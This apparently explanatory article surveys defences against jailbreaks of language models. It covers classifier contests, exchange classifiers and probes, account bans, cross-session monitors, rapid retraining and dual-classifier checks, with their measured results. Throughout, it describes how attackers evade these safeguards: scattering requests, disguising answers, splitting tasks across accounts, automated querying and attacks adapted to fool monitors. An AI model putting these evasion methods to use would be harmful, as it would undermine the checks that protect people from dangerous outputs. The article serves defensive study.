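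In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions. One report seemed to, but it relied on a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports.

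The prototype was far too strict for real use because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not included in its training, compared with 14% for the language model alone. However, the contest participants never attacked this version, and a prepared list of attempts, unlike a person, can't adapt to the classifier's responses.

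Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial protection helps when a task has many steps. They assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a task has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers to all of them only 0.6% of the time. But with three independent tries at each step, the chance rises to 94% per step and 52% for all ten. A universal jailbreak removes the independence, because whatever works on the first step will probably work on the rest.

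### Reading requests and answers together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, which made it hard for the input classifier to recognize. They could also have the language model disguise its answer, which the output classifier then had to judge without seeing the request. These attacks often make the model's answers worse. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

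The group's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, so the group then built a two-stage cascade. A small classifier screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a larger one, which makes the final decision.

Their final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. Like the classifier of 3s and 7s, the probe is a weighted sum plus a constant, but its inputs are numbers that the language model already computes while writing, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score combines the two models' scores in nearly equal parts.

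Anthropic held contests for all four designs, this time with eight forbidden questions. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The amount of computation is relative to the first design.

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Contest queries | Queries per vulnerability | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
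|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain. If the final system were only as secure as the cascade, there would be about a 50% chance of participants finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If it were only as secure as the first design, the chance would be about 12%. The contests also differed in their questions and rewards.

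Most of the reduction from the earlier 0.38 points to the 0.05% refusal rate did not come from the new design. Cunningham's group measured only 0.073% for its own version of the older one.

The number of queries per vulnerability is the closest this field has to a measured query budget, but it mostly reflects what contest participants could do. Experts working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reported that automated querying had got past leading safety classifiers, including Anthropic's. Those tests took place in November 2025, the month before Anthropic tried its final system on real traffic.

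The accounts in those tests were exempt from bans. Davies and colleagues expect that ordinary accounts would probably have been closed after repeated flags, and they recommend that providers monitor queries in batches as well as one at a time.

### Acting against accounts

A provider can cut off a persistent attacker without changing the classifier. This is harder when people reach the language model through another company's product, because the provider may see only that company's account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that such companies attach a safety identifier to each request. The identifier is a code that stands for one user, such as a hashed email address.

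According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, when OpenAI identifies a violation with high confidence, it completely blocks that user's identifier and cannot currently reverse the block. The company that runs the product has to stop the blocked person from opening a new account, and the whole company can lose access after repeated violations, so it has a strong reason to look for people who return under new names. It may also know more about its customers than OpenAI does, but its use of safety identifiers is optional.

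OpenAI also documents some milder measures. For its GPT-5.6 models, if an account has recently made many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily check every request from it, whatever the subject. Activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can trigger these checks in ChatGPT and vice versa. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* adds that a check may delay or withhold an answer, but does not in itself mean that the user has broken a rule. If suspicious cybersecurity activity passes set thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily suspend access to the models concerned.

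A provider shouldn't close accounts after only a few flags, because some will belong to honest users who send many requests. Temporary checks do less harm when the classifier is wrong. Suppose honest users have 0.05% of their requests refused, the rate for Anthropic's final system. Someone who sends 50 requests a day would have one refused about every 40 days, but an automated coding assistant that sends 1,000 a day would reach seven refusals in two weeks and lose its account under the seven-violation rule used in earlier examples.

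Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, about eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. These bans can be for any violation of Anthropic's terms, including use from unsupported regions, so the figures do not show how many of the banned accounts were used to search for jailbreaks.

### Judging requests in groups

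An attacker can also divide a harmful task among several accounts so that each part looks innocent. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against thirty targets, splitting the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic discovered the attack by combining evidence from separate sessions.

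Brown's group designed a monitor that does this while requests are still arriving:

1. A standard safety classifier reads each request, along with the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares this list with the average list for each existing group of requests. The request joins the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
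4. If the request looks suspicious, or its group has collected enough suspicious requests from other sessions, a second language model reads it together with the most suspicious earlier ones. This model then allows or refuses the request.

Comparing each request with group averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. Few requests reach the second model, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. But the second model takes earlier requests as input, so the operator has to store their text, which is a greater privacy risk than storing image hashes, as Blacklight does.

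The group tested the monitor on simulated hacking campaigns, each split among several accounts and hidden in ordinary traffic. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | In groups | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
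| 100 | Each conversation alone | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | In groups | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping catches more campaigns at a similar false-alarm rate, but that rate, 1.47% of harmless conversations, is high. Even if there were only 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor would wrongly refuse about 1.5 harmless conversations for each harmful one in the traffic. If only one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, it would wrongly refuse about 1,470 for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues also found that the advantage of grouping shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

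Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its workings. They found that varying the wording could spread one attack across neighbouring groups, so the final version draws evidence from several related groups. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse variations of the same jailbreak across sessions and accounts.

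In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues reported that a defence based on this design reduced the success rates of two attacks not adapted to it from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but adapted attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time. Feng's group found much the same for stateful image detectors. The defence in these tests had no information about accounts, so the results do not show how well it would work alongside account bans.

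### When honest requests look alike

Near-copies of a picture have nearly the same pixel values, but two requests for the same thing can have hardly a word in common. Small changes in wording can also reverse the meaning, as in "How do I stop a fire from spreading?" and "How do I get a fire to spread?" A monitor for text therefore has to compare meanings, and the embedding model it relies on can make mistakes.

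Honest users also often send similar requests to language models. Students in a class may ask about the same homework, and a company's program may send the same instructions with every customer's question. Many near-copies of an image are often enough to suggest an attack, although security cameras and popular pictures also produce them. But similarity between text requests only shows which ones to consider together, so another model has to decide whether the group is harmful.

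In the version that Sabolić and colleagues tested, once the second model judges a group of requests harmful, the defence refuses every later request that falls into that group. Suppose an attacker's requests share a group with 3,000 daily questions about pesticide poisoning from farmers, nurses and worried parents. Blocking the group would stop the attacker's requests there, but the defence would also refuse those 3,000 honest questions every day, and the people asking them would have no way of knowing that somebody else's requests were the reason.

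Brown's version does less damage, because the second model makes a separate decision about each request. But in a group with many suspicious requests, the operator may have to run that model far more often. An honest question may also look worse when the model reads it next to an attacker's.

### Retraining after an attack

An operator who discovers a jailbreak can retrain the classifier to recognize it. This addresses a specific known weakness, unlike renewing a model pool after a set number of queries, but it can't begin until somebody notices the attack.

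Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a defence can adapt to new jailbreaks from very few examples. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each kind, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. Training an input classifier on these imitations, along with harmless requests, reduced the success rate of the same kinds of attack by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants the defence had not seen by a factor of more than 15.

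When retraining included the imitations, about 1.3% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over the known kinds and the new variants, compared with about 12% when it didn't. The group also had a language model write text-matching rules to block the attacks. These rules worked well on the known kinds but much less well on the variants.

Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards, for example through a slower review of the answers. They also point out that retraining is a poor defence if a single answer could cause serious harm. Retraining is more useful when an attacker needs a long series of answers, since the operator may be able to block the jailbreak before the attacker has them all.

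*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The system keeps all the examples that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and some of the easier ones. It then trains a new classifier on everything it has kept so far, so that the new classifier still detects older threats.

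An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did most of the work. In about two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the models writing the examples did not handle well.

The harmless examples matter because a classifier can also block harmless requests written in an unfamiliar style. Before retraining, Sangfor's classifier caught 97% of harmful requests framed as role-play but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. After retraining, it caught about 98% of the harmful requests and blocked fewer than 2% of the harmless ones.

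Even if retraining a classifier takes only a day, an automated search may finish first. The retrained classifier can still stop the attacker from reusing the result. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defence that is updated during the attack to interrupt the search itself. A small model rewrites each request before the language model receives it. The defence updates this model after every five requests, treating any request that the language model refused as harmful and making similar refusals more likely. Because an attack sends many similar requests, the updates could all push the small model in one direction, so the method weakens changes that repeat recent ones.

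In one test on a version of GPT-4, an attack succeeded 69% of the time with no defence, 43% with rewriting alone and 30% with the updates. Answers to harmless questions improved slightly by the group's measure. But if the language model wrongly refuses a harmless request, this method trains on the mistake. Sangfor keeps a person in the process partly to stop attackers from corrupting the training data this way.

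Automatic updates also depend on detecting the right inputs. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that retrains on requests unlike those it was trained on. It needed a median of only two update steps to adapt to a new attack, but in Ming's tests it never adapted to two of the six new threats. Both were kinds of misinformation that read like ordinary text, so they didn't trigger an update.

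### Comparing two classifiers

An operator can also run inputs through a second classifier to find those that fool the deployed one. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, treats a large difference between the two scores as a warning. The second classifier may still score an input as harmful when an attacker has altered it to fool the deployed one.

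In one test, this method flagged 37 of 49 harmful inputs (76%) that had fooled the deployed classifier. With the best choice of second classifier, it flagged 94%. The remaining inputs fooled both classifiers. The method flagged only 1 of 50 inputs that both classifiers had correctly classified as harmful, because their scores differed little. These misses matter less because the deployed classifier can block those inputs on its own.

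Attackers who know that two classifiers' scores are being compared can try to fool both at once. In a test where the attacker could see inside two closely related classifiers, 11 of 20 attacks ended with both giving a "safe" score. In another test, the attacker's attempt to keep the two scores close made the attack fail on 70% of requests with one pair of classifiers, but only 30% with another. An operator would therefore need to test the pair it plans to use.

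The second classifier can also fail without anyone noticing. Some language models write hidden reasoning before they give a score, and a strict limit on output length can cut them off before they reach the score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. If the operator's software replaces a missing score with a default such as "safe", the check does nothing.

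Changing the second classifier regularly might make it harder for an attacker to fool both, but this remains untested.
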